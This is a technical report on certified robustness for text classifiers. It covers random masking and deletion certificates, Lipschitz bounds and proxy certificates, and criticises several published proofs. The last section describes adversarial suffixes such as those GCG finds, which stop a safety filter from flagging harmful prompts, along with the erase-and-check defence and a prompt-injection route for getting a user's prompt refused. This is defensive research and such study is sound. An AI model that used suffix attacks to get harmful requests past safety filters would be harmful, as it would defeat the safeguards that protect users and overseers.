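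Masking suits labels that can still be inferred when most of the text is hidden. News topics often can, because many words in a sports report relate to sport, but sentiment may depend on one word. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a text whose only positive word is "love". Once more than half of the words are hidden, most copies lack "love" and the majority vote becomes unreliable. On SST-2, a two-label version of the film-review sentences, accuracy fell from 92.4% with 30% of words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden and 49.6% with 90% hidden, which is about the same as guessing.

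The attacker may replace the r words with anything, including typos and words that change the meaning. The guarantee does not cover deletions. *CERT-ED* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2024) provides certificates for edit distance by deleting tokens at random instead of masking them. *RobustMask* (2025) extends the masking argument to models that rank documents.

### Zeng's extra factor

The bound above assumes that every copy with a visible altered word had voted for the winner before the attack. Some may have voted for another label already, and the attacker cannot take away a vote that the winner never had. Zeng and colleagues therefore multiply D by β, the share of those copies that voted for the winner on the original text:

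p_c(x′) ≥ p_c(x) − β·D.

This is a theorem for any given set of altered positions, but β depends on which words the attacker picks, which the defender does not know. Zeng and colleagues estimated β by averaging over 200 random choices of positions, found it very close to the winner's overall vote share p, and used p in its place. The condition becomes p·(1 − D) > 1/2. In the 50-word example, the vote share needed to withstand five altered words falls from 92% to 87%. The maximum stays at six altered words because the condition still fails when D is above one half.

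An attacker, however, can choose which words to alter. Suppose the base classifier is right on 88% of the copies, and all its mistakes are on copies that show none of the five most informative words. An attacker who alters those five words affects only copies that the classifier had labeled correctly, so β is 1. These make up 42% of all copies, so the correct label's share can drop to 46%, which is too low to win a vote between two labels. The approximate rule would have certified this text, because 0.88 × 0.577 = 0.508, which is above one half. A valid certificate has to use β = 1, as Levine and Feizi did, or find the largest β over every set of positions. There are 2.1 million such sets for five words out of 50.

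### From a sample of votes to a guarantee

A 200-word text has about 10^27 ways to keep 20 words visible, so computing exact vote shares is infeasible. Instead, the program draws N random copies, counts the m votes for the winner, and calculates a lower bound on the winner's true share. This bound has at most a small probability α of being too high. The usual choice is the Clopper-Pearson bound, published in 1934. It is the share at which a count of m or higher would have probability exactly α, which equals the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters m and N − m + 1.

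If 94 of 100 copies vote for the winner, the lower bound at α = 0.05 is 88.5%. If 4,700 of 5,000 do, the bound is about 93.4%. The observed share is 94% in both cases, but according to the table above, the first result certifies four altered words and the second certifies five.

The program needs two separate batches of altered copies, one to pick the winning label and another to estimate that label's share of the votes. Using the same votes for both would tend to overestimate the share of a label that won partly by chance. Zeng and colleagues used 1,000 copies for the first step and 5,000 for the second, so certifying their 1,000 test texts took up to six million model runs.

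Their permitted error rate, α = 0.05, is high for a guarantee. Lowering it to 0.001 would reduce the bound for 4,700 votes in 5,000 only from 93.4% to about 93%. Ye and colleagues used 5,000 copies and a failure probability of 1%, with a cruder formula (Hoeffding's inequality) that subtracts 4.6 percentage points from the winner's lead when there are two labels.

The certificate applies to the exact majority vote over all possible altered copies of a text. A deployed system uses only a random sample of these copies, so when the vote is close it can return a different label by chance. Zeng and colleagues used only 100 copies per prediction when they tested RanMASK against attack programs.

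### What masking costs on AG News

AG News items average about 43 words. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate model for each masking rate, using RoBERTa, a refined version of BERT. They report the median certified radius, the largest number of altered words that more than half of the test texts can withstand. The last column is calculated here from the formula for D, assuming a 43-word text and a unanimous vote.

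| Words hidden | Accuracy | Reported median radius | Highest radius the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96.2% | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 93.9% | 3 | 2 |
| 90% | 91.1% | 5 | 6 |
| 95% | 85.8% | 5 | 12 |

Raising the share of altered words from 40% to 90% lowers accuracy by five points and increases the reported radius from 1 to 5. Above 90%, too little of the original text remains for classification, and accuracy drops without any gain in radius.

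The reported radii appear to be one too high. With 60% of the words visible, altering a single word can affect 60% of the votes. At most 40% are certain to stay the same, whatever β is, which is short of a majority, so no text can have a radius of 1. Zeng and colleagues' published algorithm increases the number of altered words until the check fails, then returns the number at which it failed instead of the last number that passed. If their code did the same, the correct median radii are 0 at 40% masking and 4 at 90%. The approximation for β also inflates the radii slightly. For a 43-word text with four visible words, a vote share of 80% passes the approximate rule for four altered words but the strict rule for only three.

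*MaskPure* (2024), which fills in the masked words before classifying, has the same oddity. It gives a median radius of 1 with only 10% of words hidden, even though one altered word can then affect 90% of the votes.

RanMASK did well against actual attack programs, though part of this result is misleading. TextFooler, a program that swaps in synonyms, cut an undefended model's accuracy on AG News to 15.8%, while RanMASK with 90% masking kept 55.1%. But a BERT version of RanMASK kept 68.6% with only 5% of words hidden, a rate at which no certificate is possible. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the voting. TextFooler chooses each swap based on how the model's scores change, and near-unanimous votes hardly change. When they averaged the base classifier's scores instead of counting votes, accuracy fell to 13.2% at 5% masking but was still 47.3% at 90% masking.

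*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) supports the same conclusion. Random masking resisted attacks best when the prediction came from a single random copy and became weaker as the system averaged over more copies, which suggests that the randomness was mostly confusing the attacker. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023) reports that another attack program, MAYA, reduced RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%. These results don't contradict the certificates, since an attack may alter more words than the certified radius covers.

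### Reordering, insertion and deletion

Replacing words with random synonyms or masks doesn't change the position of any word. *Text-CRS* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) extended smoothing to four kinds of edit, with a different random alteration for each. It represents a text as a list of embeddings and a list of positions, and applies noise to one or both. The radius measures something different for each kind of edit.

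- Substitution: the program draws synonyms at random, with closer ones more likely. The radius adds up how far down its list of synonyms each word has moved. A radius of 200 on a 50-word text allows every word to become any of its four closest synonyms.
- Reordering: the program shuffles words within groups. The radius is the total number of places that words have moved, so swapping two neighbours counts as 2.
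- Insertion: the program shuffles the whole text and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to the embeddings. The radius is a distance between embeddings.
- Deletion: the program shuffles the whole text and blanks each word with a fixed probability. The radius is a number of words.

The insertion radius is σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), where σ is the noise level, p_A and p_B are the top two labels' shares of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1 and shares of 97.7% and 2.3%, the radius is about 2. Zhang and colleagues measured distances between words and found that a BERT classifier with a radius of 2 withstands about 53% of random insertions drawn from the five closest words, and about 11% of those from the 50 closest. An attacker who can insert any word will therefore usually be outside the radius.

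The table shows certified accuracy for BERT at the lowest noise level, next to the accuracy of an ordinary BERT on unaltered texts.

| Dataset | Ordinary accuracy | Substitution | Reordering | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 93.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| IMDB | 91.5% | 89.6% | 92.2% | 90.8% | 91.4% |

Each certified figure comes from 500 test texts, with 100,000 random copies per text and α = 0.001. Some are higher than the ordinary accuracy, probably because the test sample is small. The percentages have no stated radius, so they seem to count every correctly labelled text with a certificate of any size, and they fall as the required radius grows. For substitution, Text-CRS beat SAFER in 17 of 18 combinations of dataset, model and noise level. With BERT on IMDB at low noise, for example, it scored 89.6% to SAFER's 86.4%.

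At the highest noise level, the reordering program shuffles the whole text, and BERT still reached 94.4% on AG News and 91.8% on IMDB. A full shuffle makes every order equally likely, so the original word order cannot affect the result, and the true guarantee is stronger than the radius implies. This works only because topic and sentiment can mostly be identified without word order. It would not work for a task in which "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" need different labels.

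Heavy noise is also hard to learn from. A BERT classifier trained directly on IMDB with σ = 1.5 was right only 50% of the time. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 84% by starting from a model already trained with light noise.

### Letting a language model fill the gaps

Large language models are seldom trained to classify text that is mostly mask symbols, and many users cannot retrain them. Self-denoised smoothing, which Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids retraining by asking the model to fill in the masked words and then classify the completed text.

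The masking certificate holds unchanged when a model fills in the masked words, provided it uses only the visible words. The filling and classifying steps then form a single base classifier that reads masked text. If every altered word is masked, the original and altered texts produce the same masked copy, so the votes have the same distribution. Poor or wrong fillings lose votes and shrink the radius, but the certificate remains valid.

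*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with plain masking on ChatGPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, and introduced a method with three changes. First, a language model ranks the words by importance and drops the least important, which leaves a short text of fixed length. CluCERT then replaces the masked words with synonyms from WordNet, a public dictionary of word relations, and similar sources, which saves a call to the language model. Finally, it groups the altered copies by meaning and counts only the votes of the largest group, on the assumption that the other copies mostly contain bad substitutions.

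The table gives average certified radii in words, computed from 1,000 copies per text at α = 0.05. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and the decision is the final number. All methods used the shortened texts.

| Method | SST-2 | AG News | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| RanMASK | 1.24 | 2.78 | 0.80 |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 1.38 | 3.08 | 0.92 |
| CluCERT without grouping | 1.51 | 3.38 | 1.05 |
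| CluCERT | 1.58 | 3.51 | 1.16 |

Grouping adds about a tenth of a word. CluCERT was also about 6.8 times as fast as self-denoised smoothing.

### Does discarding copies keep the bound valid?

In general it does not. The bound on the shift holds for shares of all the copies, but CluCERT applies it to shares of only the copies that remain after filtering.

This can fail for the 50-word text with five visible words. Suppose the filter discards half of the copies and the other half all vote "positive". The filtered share is 100%, so the rule for two labels certifies any r with D below one half, which means up to six altered words. If the attacker alters three words, at least one of them is visible in 27.6% of all copies. In the worst case, all of these copies had survived the filter and now vote "negative". That leaves only 22.4% of all copies voting "positive", so the decision flips even though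 the certificate covered six altered words.

A correct version is possible if the filter judges each copy separately by a fixed rule. The winner's lead among accepted copies, measured as a share of all copies, must then exceed 2D. In the example the lead is 50 percentage points, so D must be below 0.25 and the certificate covers two words.

CluCERT's filter is different because which group is largest depends on the whole batch. Altered words could therefore change which copies count, including copies in which those words are hidden. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues also drop copies that are too dissimilar to the received text, so the same copy might be kept when compared with the original text but dropped when compared with the altered one. The Clopper-Pearson bound has a similar problem because it assumes independent votes, while the grouping selects votes jointly.

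Wang and colleagues offer a theorem about filtering, which states that the certified radius grows if grouping raises the winner's share by some amount ε and lowers every rival's share by at least ε. Their proof puts the filtered shares into the unfiltered bound without showing that the bound still holds when the input changes, which is what needs proving. Even if the bound did hold, the radius would not always grow, because it is a whole number. In the 50-word example, it stays at three when the winner's share rises from 80% to 81%.

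The synonym step creates a more basic problem. The proof for the unfiltered vote assumes that the original and altered texts produce the same copy if every altered word is hidden. This holds when the replacements depend only on visible words, but CluCERT replaces each hidden word with one of its synonyms. If an attacker changes "good" to "awful", CluCERT may replace "awful" with "terrible", where it would have replaced "good" with "fine". The alteration then affects every copy, so the formula for D no longer describes the overlap. SAFER also draws synonyms of the received word, but its bound accounts for how much the synonym lists of the original and altered words differ.

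Wang and colleagues also replace an unknown factor like Zeng's β with the vote share, and they state that this assumes the attacker's choice of words is independent of the model's predictions. The radius applies to the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text, where changing a single word might alter the ranking and therefore several of the words kept.

CluCERT's radii are therefore best read as estimates. Its results under attack are good and do not depend on the proof. With Vicuna, an open-weight chat model, on AG News, the attack program TextBugger succeeded on 29.8% of texts against CluCERT, compared with 34.4% for self-denoised smoothing and 47.1% for RanMASK. For DeepWordBug, which misspells words, the figures were 26.9%, 30.9% and 42.6%.

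## Character edits, typos and edit distance

The masking certificates in the previous section cover attacks that replace a fixed number of words, but not attacks that add or remove words. Typing errors can do both, since a missing space merges two words and an extra space splits one. Certificates that cover these changes use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. It is also called Levenshtein distance, after Vladimir Levenshtein, who introduced it in the 1960s.

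### Counting in characters or in tokens

Turning "form" into "from" takes two character edits, because both middle letters have to change, although most typists would call it one slip. At the word level, it is one substitution.

Deleting the space in "not good" is one character edit but two word edits, because "notgood" replaces one word and the other is deleted. Conversely, replacing "good" with "terrible" is one word edit but eight character edits, because the words share no letters and the longer one has eight.

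If words are defined as the text between spaces, one character edit amounts to at most two word edits, so a certificate for six word edits covers any three character edits. Language models usually read smaller tokens, and there is no fixed conversion between character edits and token edits. A common word such as "excellent" may be a single token, while "excelllent" may split into three. The extra letter then amounts to three token edits, one substitution and two insertions. Conversely, a certificate for three character edits does not cover the replacement of even one longer word.

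*CERT-ED*, an edit-distance certificate for text by Huang and colleagues, defines the unit of editing as part of the threat model, separately from the defended model's tokenizer. In their experiments, the unit is a word separated by spaces. The procedure deletes whole words before the model splits the text into tokens, so a misspelled word counts as one edit however many tokens it becomes.

### Intervals for swapped characters

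Researchers first applied interval bound propagation, which computes limits for every value in a network, to both character and synonym substitutions in 2019. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Po-Sen Huang, Robert Stanforth and colleagues let an attacker replace characters with their neighbours on an English keyboard. Simply putting a box around the alternatives at each position is useless here because, if any position may change, the boxes together also admit texts in which every character has changed.

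The 2019 method instead runs each variant with one swap through the first layers of the network. It draws the box only after the pooling layer, which combines all positions into one list of numbers. For several swaps, it stretches the region for one swap, which works because swaps at different positions move the embeddings independently. If one swap moves them by a and another by b, the two together move them by a + b. This is halfway between 2a and 2b, so a region that contains every one-swap move at double length also contains every two-swap move.

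An insertion breaks this argument because it shifts all the later characters. It also adds many more variants to check. An AG News item has at most 722 variants when one character can be swapped for a keyboard neighbour. Abad Rocamora and colleagues adapted the method to arbitrary insertions, deletions and substitutions, and counted up to 85,686 variants. With that many, the intervals no longer save any work. On one of their AG News classifiers, running the whole network on every variant took 29 seconds per text and showed that 62.1% of texts were robust to any one edit. The interval method took 32 seconds and certified 29.1%.

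Two related systems let the user specify the permitted changes as rules, such as "delete a stop word, at most twice" or "swap two neighbouring letters, at most once". A3T, which Yuhao Zhang, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni published in 2020, is a training method that searches for damaging examples of some rules and covers the others with intervals. Their 2021 system, ARC, certifies LSTMs. For each position and each number of rules used so far, ARC keeps one box around all the states the network could be in, and it computes each box from earlier ones. A 20-word text with up to three uses of a single rule needs about 80 boxes, regardless of the number of variants. ARC can easily handle insertions and deletions because an LSTM's running state isn't divided into fixed word positions. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) points out that ARC is practical only for small sets of rules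 and works only on LSTMs.

### One code for many typos

Another approach removes typos before the text reaches the classifier. *Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) does this with an encoder that maps each word, correctly spelled or not, to a code that stands for a group of words. The classifier receives only the codes, so if every permitted typo of a word has the same code as the word itself, none of those typos can change the decision.

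Some typos can come from either of two words. For example, deleting the "r" from "form" or "from" gives "fom". The encoder can put both words in one group, but then the classifier can't tell them apart. If it keeps them separate, "fom" will have the wrong code for one of them. Jones and colleagues choose the groups to balance these two problems. Their approach is a milder version of the grouping baseline for synonyms.

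Certification then requires running the classifier on every possible encoding of the sentence. Suppose a 20-word sentence has three words that can each receive one of two codes, depending on the typo, and 17 words that always receive the same code. The sentence has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible encodings, so eight runs are enough to determine exactly whether any allowed typos change the prediction. This works with any classifier, including BERT. Across six language-understanding tasks, BERT with these encodings had an average robust accuracy of 71.3% against up to one typo per word. A defence that used a spelling corrector had an accuracy of only 35.3% under a simple attack.

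The guarantee depends on the list of typos. A second typo in the same word may lead to a code that nobody checked, and a missing space changes the number of words.

### The deletion certificate

Random deletion needs no list of permitted changes. RS-Del makes many shortened copies of a text by deleting each token independently with probability p, often 0.9 or more, then labels the text by majority vote over the copies.

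Suppose the attacker has replaced r tokens of the original text. All r positions vanish from a copy with probability p^r, and what is left is the same whether the copy came from the original or from the altered text. The votes on those copies are therefore the same too. Let v be the winner's share of the vote on the text that the defender received. At most 1 − p^r of all copies show an altered token, so at least v − (1 − p^r) of the winning votes come from copies in which every altered token has gone. The original text has those votes as well:

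winner's share on the original ≥ v − 1 + p^r.

The decision holds if this is at least the threshold t, normally one half. That requires p^r ≥ 1 + t − v. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log p is negative, gives

r ≤ log(1 + t − v) / log p.

With p = 0.9, v = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the right-hand side is log 0.55 / log 0.9 = 5.67, so the certified radius is 5. As a check, 0.9^5 is 0.590, which leaves the winner at least 54.0% of the vote after five edits. With six edits, 0.9^6 is 0.531 and the guaranteed share drops to 48.1%.

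Randomly deleting tokens protects against every kind of edit, including insertion. The random changes only have to make the copies of two similar texts overlap, and deletion does this by removing the places where the texts differ. Random insertion would have to add the attacker's own tokens to have the same effect.

The bound changes if the attacker can make only one kind of edit. If the attacker inserted r tokens, the copies of the original correspond to the copies of the received text that lost all r tokens, which make up a share p^r of the total. In the worst case, these include all of the 5% wrong votes, so the wrong share on the original is at most 0.05/p^r. If the attacker deleted r tokens, a copy of the original loses those same tokens with probability p^r, so the winning label's share on the original is at least p^r × v.

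| What the attacker may have done | Condition | Radius at p = 0.9, v = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted r tokens | p^r ≥ (1 − v)/(1 − t) | 21 |
| Deleted r tokens | p^r ≥ t/v | 6 |
| Any r edits | p^r ≥ 1 + t − v | 5 |

For a mixture of edits, Huang and colleagues start from the longest sequence of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, because copies that keep only these tokens can come from either text. They prove that, for a given number of edits, substitutions give the lowest bound, so the last row of the table holds for any mixture. The bound is not the best possible, so a text may well withstand more edits than its radius. It does not account for the several ways the same short copy can arise, for instance when "the" survives from different places. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, the standard tool for finding the exact worst case, was intractable for edit distance.

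### From malware to news

Huang and colleagues developed RS-Del to detect malicious software. The tokens are the bytes of a Windows program, and the classifier is MalConv, a convolutional network that reads raw bytes. The table below shows the results on one of their two datasets. The middle column was calculated for this report from the formula, assuming a unanimous vote.

| Bytes deleted | Highest radius the bound allows | Reported median radius | Accuracy |
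|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6 | 6 | 97.1% |
| 97% | 22 | 22 | 97.4% |
| 99% | 68 | 68 | 98.1% |
| 99.5% | 138 | 137 | 96.5% |
| 99.9% | 692 | 688 | 83.7% |

The undefended network classified 98.9% of files correctly. The median radius is almost at its maximum in every row, so on a typical file the model gave nearly all the copies the same label, and the deletion rate alone determined the radius. With 99.5% of bytes deleted, certified accuracy was 91% at a distance of 128 bytes. Checking that distance by brute force would take more than 10^308 runs of the model.

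A program can be long enough to remain recognisable after losing 99.5% of its bytes. A 250,000-byte file would still have about 1,250 bytes, but a 40-word news item would usually have no words left.

Although 128 bytes is a tiny part of a program, the certificate covers more edits than an attacker would need to evade most of a widely used set of hand-written detection rules. Huang and colleagues ran these rules on a sample of files, and 83% of the matches depended on fewer than 128 bytes.

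They also lowered the threshold for labeling a file malicious to well under half of the votes, because attackers want malware to pass as harmless and rarely want the opposite. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without loss of accuracy. By the formula, that radius corresponds to a threshold of about 5%. At that threshold, a harmless file would need about 95% of the votes to keep its label, and its radius could not exceed 11 bytes.

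CERT-ED brought the method to text in 2024 and extended it to more than two labels. Its condition uses the winning label's lead over the runner-up, which gives a larger radius when the remaining votes are split among several labels. With p = 0.9, a winner with 65% of the vote has a radius of 1 under the majority rule, but a radius of 3 under the new rule if the runner-up has 10%.

Huang and colleagues compared CERT-ED with RanMASK, the masking method, on five datasets, with RoBERTa as the base classifier for both. The datasets cover topic classification, film reviews, spam (Spam-assassin), and unreliable or satirical news (LUN and SatNews). Each row gives accuracy and median radius in words at the best of three deletion or masking rates.

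| Dataset | Average words | Undefended | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 94.8% | 93.9%, radius 2 | 93.3%, radius 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 93.5% | 86.9%, radius 2 | 88.3%, radius 2 |
| Spam-assassin | 228 | 98.0% | 97.7%, radius 6 | 97.8%, radius 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 99.2% | 97.9%, radius 6 | 98.3%, radius 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 94.2% | 90.1%, radius 7 | 92.1%, radius 8 |

At the same radius, CERT-ED guarantees more than a substitution-only certificate because it also covers insertions and deletions. To compare the two, Huang and colleagues counted the texts each certificate covers, assuming a vocabulary of 50,265 words. At the same certified accuracy on SatNews, CERT-ED covered up to 10^10 times as many texts. It is also about three times as fast, because the copies of the text it classifies are short.

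The exception is AG News, where RanMASK had higher accuracy (92.4% against 91.7%) and a larger median radius (4 against 3) with 90% of words removed. Masks preserve the positions of the remaining words, which matters more when only four are left. The RanMASK paper reported a radius of 5 at this removal rate, so the 4 found here supports the suspicion that its published radii were one too high.

The masks hurt accuracy on long texts. At a 95% rate on IMDB, RanMASK's accuracy fell to 50%, which is chance level, while CERT-ED kept 85.6%. Still, CERT-ED's radii on IMDB are far below the maximum, which is 6 at a deletion rate of 90%. Deletion, like masking, often removes the one word that decides the sentiment, whereas spam and fake news tend to have identifying signs throughout the text.

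Text-CRS treats insertion, deletion and substitution separately. Huang and colleagues show that its certificates imply an edit-distance radius of 0 for any text longer than two words, so it is not an alternative here.

Against attack programs, CERT-ED did better than RanMASK in 38 of 50 comparisons. Surprisingly, most of its weak results were against the two programs that can insert words. On IMDB, RanMASK kept 81.9% accuracy against one of them, while CERT-ED kept 71.1%. This is partly because each attack had ten minutes per text and a timeout counted as a failure, so CERT-ED, the faster defence, faced more attempts. On AG News, the other word-inserting program made an average of 8,891 queries against CERT-ED and 4,253 against RanMASK.

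### A limit on how far one edit can move the score

A third kind of certificate involves neither enumeration nor voting. If the classifier's score can't change by more than a fixed amount per edit, the size of its lead shows how many edits it can survive. Let g be the winning label's lead over a rival on the text x, and G a number such that, for every other text x′,

|g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ G × (edit distance between x and x′).

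The Lipschitz constant G is the most that one edit can reduce the predicted class's lead, g, over a rival class. The certified radius is the smallest value of g/G across all rival classes, rounded down. For example, with a lead of 0.7 and G = 0.3, two edits can reduce the lead by at most 0.6, so the radius is 2.

The difficulty is finding G. Edit distance applies to characters, but the layers of a network pass on sequences of vectors. *LipsLev*, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues, measures these with an extension of edit distance in which inserting or deleting a vector costs its length, and replacing one vector with another costs the distance between them. Each layer can then have its own constant:

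- Embedding layer: the length of the longest character vector, or the largest distance between two of them, whichever is greater. That is the most one edit can do.
- Convolutional layer: the sum of the sizes of its weight matrices, one for each place in the filter window, since a changed vector passes through every place in turn.
- Last layer: the size of the difference between the weights of the two labels.

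Multiplying these constants gives G. The network sums its values over all positions before the last layer, so texts of different lengths need no special treatment.

In an ordinary network the product is far too large. A normally trained convolutional classifier labeled 87.2% of held-out SST-2 sentences correctly, but its G was 129, and none of its correct answers could be certified against even one edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer by its own constant throughout training, which keeps G at 1 or below. With this change, accuracy fell to 66.6%, and 7.2% of sentences could be certified against one edit.

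LipsLev does better on test data, though not always by a useful margin. On AG News, it certified 38.8% of texts at one character edit, while the brute-force check found 62.1% to be robust, so it failed to certify more than a third of the robust texts. A classifier that gave every text the same topic would be right on about a quarter of AG News under any attack, which is better than LipsLev's 13.9% at two edits. A constant answer also beats LipsLev on SST-2 at one edit, where it is right more than half the time and LipsLev's best certified accuracy was 18.7%.

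Long texts are easier to certify because a single character matters less in them. On Fake-News, a collection of news articles, one model had 75.3% certified accuracy at two edits, close to its 79.3% accuracy under attack. This test used only 50 articles because the slower methods would otherwise have taken too long. On AG News, too, the certified texts were longer, averaging 259 characters against 228 for the others.

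Abad Rocamora and colleagues also ran RS-Del on their own classifiers, deleting 90% of the characters and using 5,000 copies per text. They report certified accuracy for one and two character edits.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | One edit | Two edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | LipsLev | 74.8% | 38.8% | 13.9% | 0.0097 |
| AG News | RS-Del | 48.2% | 4.6% | 0.9% | 1.68 |
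| SST-2 | LipsLev | 70.0% | 14.6% | 0.7% | 0.0047 |
| SST-2 | RS-Del | 59.2% | 22.4% | 4.9% | 0.94 |
| Fake-News | LipsLev | 98.0% | 87.3% | 71.3% | 0.0089 |
| Fake-News | RS-Del | 75.3% | 62.7% | 57.3% | 2.24 |

LipsLev is roughly 170 to 250 times as fast here, because it needs only one run of the network. The accuracy comparison is unfair to smoothing, because these classifiers did not get the training it normally requires, on text with 90% of the characters missing.

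The LipsLev certificate is deterministic and takes very little computation, but so far it works only for small convolutional networks, and adding layers lowered both accuracy and certified accuracy. It is hard to extend to transformers because their attention has no finite Lipschitz constant unless it is modified, and because one typo can change several tokens at once in the tokenizer's output. For large models, the remaining option is voting, which requires running the model many times.

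### Fewer runs, weaker guarantee

CERT-ED uses 1,000 copies of each text to choose the label and 4,000 to bound its share of the vote. Zargarbashi and colleagues (November 2026) use 2,000 runs per text as their standard, 50 for the label and 1,950 for the certificate. Their proxy certificate replaces the 1,950 certificate runs with one, so each text needs 51 runs in total, about 1/39 of the standard number.

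The saving comes from doing the expensive work in advance. The defender collects a few hundred typical texts, which need no labels, and runs the full certificate on each. The defender also makes one randomly shortened copy of each text and records how confident the base classifier is in the predicted label. In use, the proxy approves a new text if the confidence on a single shortened copy exceeds a cutoff. The cutoff has to be high enough that few of the texts without a full certificate would pass. If k of them pass, out of n in the collection, the condition is

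(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ p^r × α,

where α is the tolerated rate of false approvals and p^r is a safety margin for r altered tokens. With 499 texts, α = 5%, p = 0.9 and r = 1, the right-hand side is 4.5%, so at most 21 uncertified texts may pass.

For text, the safety margin seems to be wrong. It relies on the fact that removing r tokens from a text can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most 1/p^r, but Zargarbashi and colleagues apply this bound to attackers who insert tokens. Suppose the proxy would never approve a certain text, but inserting one word makes the classifier very confident whenever that word survives. At p = 0.9, the word survives in a tenth of the copies, so the chance of approval rises from 0 to 10%, although the bound implies that it stays at 0. The proof appears to swap insertion and deletion, in which case it covers attackers who delete tokens.

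Inserting r tokens can raise an uncertified text's chance of approval by up to 1 − p^r. On AG News, the full certificate fails on 10.7% of texts at one token, so at p = 0.9 the rate of false approvals rises by at most about one percentage point. At five tokens the certificate fails on 85.4% of texts, and the rate could rise by as much as 35 points, far beyond the 5% limit.

Even where the proof holds, the guarantee is marginal, meaning that it limits false approvals only on average, so they can cluster in one class. In a test on small images, 12% of the approvals for cats were false, compared with under 4% for ships. The guarantee also averages over which texts are collected, so an unlucky collection can give a cutoff whose false approval rate exceeds α for as long as it is in use. With 500 images in the collection and a 5% limit, the rate typically varied by about one percentage point in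 either direction.

The limit also applies to false approvals as a share of all texts, not just approved ones. This makes a large difference when few texts are approved, as the AG News results show. False approvals here apparently include every approved text that the full certificate would reject, so some of them may be robust.

| Inserted tokens | Full certificate holds | Proxy approves | False approvals, of all texts | False approvals, of approved texts |
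|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% | 4.5% | 6% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% | 3.7% | 15% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% | 3.3% | 73% |

All three rows meet the 5% limit, but at five tokens, nearly three quarters of the texts that the proxy approves lack a proof.

The proxy can also serve as a first filter, with the full certificate run only on the texts it rejects. By the paper's formula for the number of runs, AG News would then take about 620 runs per text for one inserted token and about 1,540 for three. This corrects the proxy's false rejections but not its false approvals, because the full certificate never checks the texts the proxy approves.

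## Detecting harmful prompts after tokens have been added

The voting certificates in the last two sections protect every label equally. A safety filter, like a malware detector, can use a weaker guarantee, because attackers mainly want harmful prompts to pass as safe. Erase-and-check, which Aounon Kumar, Chirag Agarwal and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in February 2025, protects only the label "harmful". Because it provides no guarantee for the label "safe", it can cover 20 or more added tokens even on a short prompt.

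Its main target is the adversarial suffix, a string at the end of a prompt that makes a model or filter treat a harmful request as acceptable. GCG, a program that other researchers released in 2023, searches for such strings automatically and usually produces gibberish. Kumar and colleagues used GCG against a small filter that had detected every harmful test prompt. Adding twelve tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

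### One remainder is the original prompt

The defender chooses a maximum erase length d. The procedure runs the safety filter on the received prompt, then on the same prompt without its last token, without its last two tokens, and so on until it has erased d tokens. If the filter flags any of these d + 1 texts, the procedure labels the received prompt harmful.

Let P be a harmful prompt that the filter flags. An attacker sends P + α, where α is any string of l tokens and l is at most d. Erasing the last l tokens leaves P, which the filter flags, so the procedure flags P + α.

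The filter's verdicts on the other remainders don't matter, and neither does the way the attacker found α. The filter can be a network of any size, because the proof never looks inside it. For a whole set of harmful prompts it follows that

share flagged under the worst attack ≥ share of the unaltered prompts that the filter flags.

If the filter's answers are partly random, the same guarantee applies to the probability that a prompt is flagged. Measuring certified accuracy therefore requires running the filter only once on each original harmful prompt, without adding or erasing tokens.

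This brute-force search is feasible because the defender starts from the received text and only has to remove the added tokens. For a suffix of up to 20 tokens, that means trying 21 possible lengths, including zero. Checking every altered version of P would be infeasible, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10^90 possible suffixes of 20 tokens.

Kumar and colleagues define three perturbation sets, for which the same proof works:

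- Suffix: up to d tokens at the end of the prompt.
- Insertion: one unbroken block of up to d tokens, anywhere in the prompt.
- Infusion: up to d tokens scattered over any positions.

For the same d, each set contains the one before it. The procedure must erase every block or every combination of tokens that the attacker might have added, so the number of checks grows quickly. For a received prompt of n tokens, insertion takes 1 + nd − d(d − 1)/2 checks, and infusion takes C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d).

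| Addition covered | Checks, 30-token prompt | Checks, 500-token prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens | 411 | 9,811 |
| Up to 3 scattered tokens | 4,526 | 20,833,751 |

The proof covers sequences of tokens, but an attacker normally sends text, which leaves a small gap. Suppose a request ends in "cat" and the attacker types "alog" directly after it. A tokenizer may read "catalog" as a single token, in which case erasing tokens cannot recover the original request. The filter may still flag the request with "catalog" erased, but the proof no longer guarantees it. Erasing characters instead of tokens would close the gap but would require several times as many checks.

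### Why safe prompts are left out

A guarantee for both labels would be harmful here even if it were possible. The requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of 520 harmful prompts, average about 16 tokens, so an attacker who can add 20 tokens can append an entire harmful request to a harmless prompt. A filter guaranteed to keep the label "safe" after every such addition would let those requests through.

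The omission lets an attacker who can add text to another person's prompt get that prompt refused, for instance by hiding a harmful sentence in a web page that the person wants summarised. For most uses, this is inconvenient but not dangerous.

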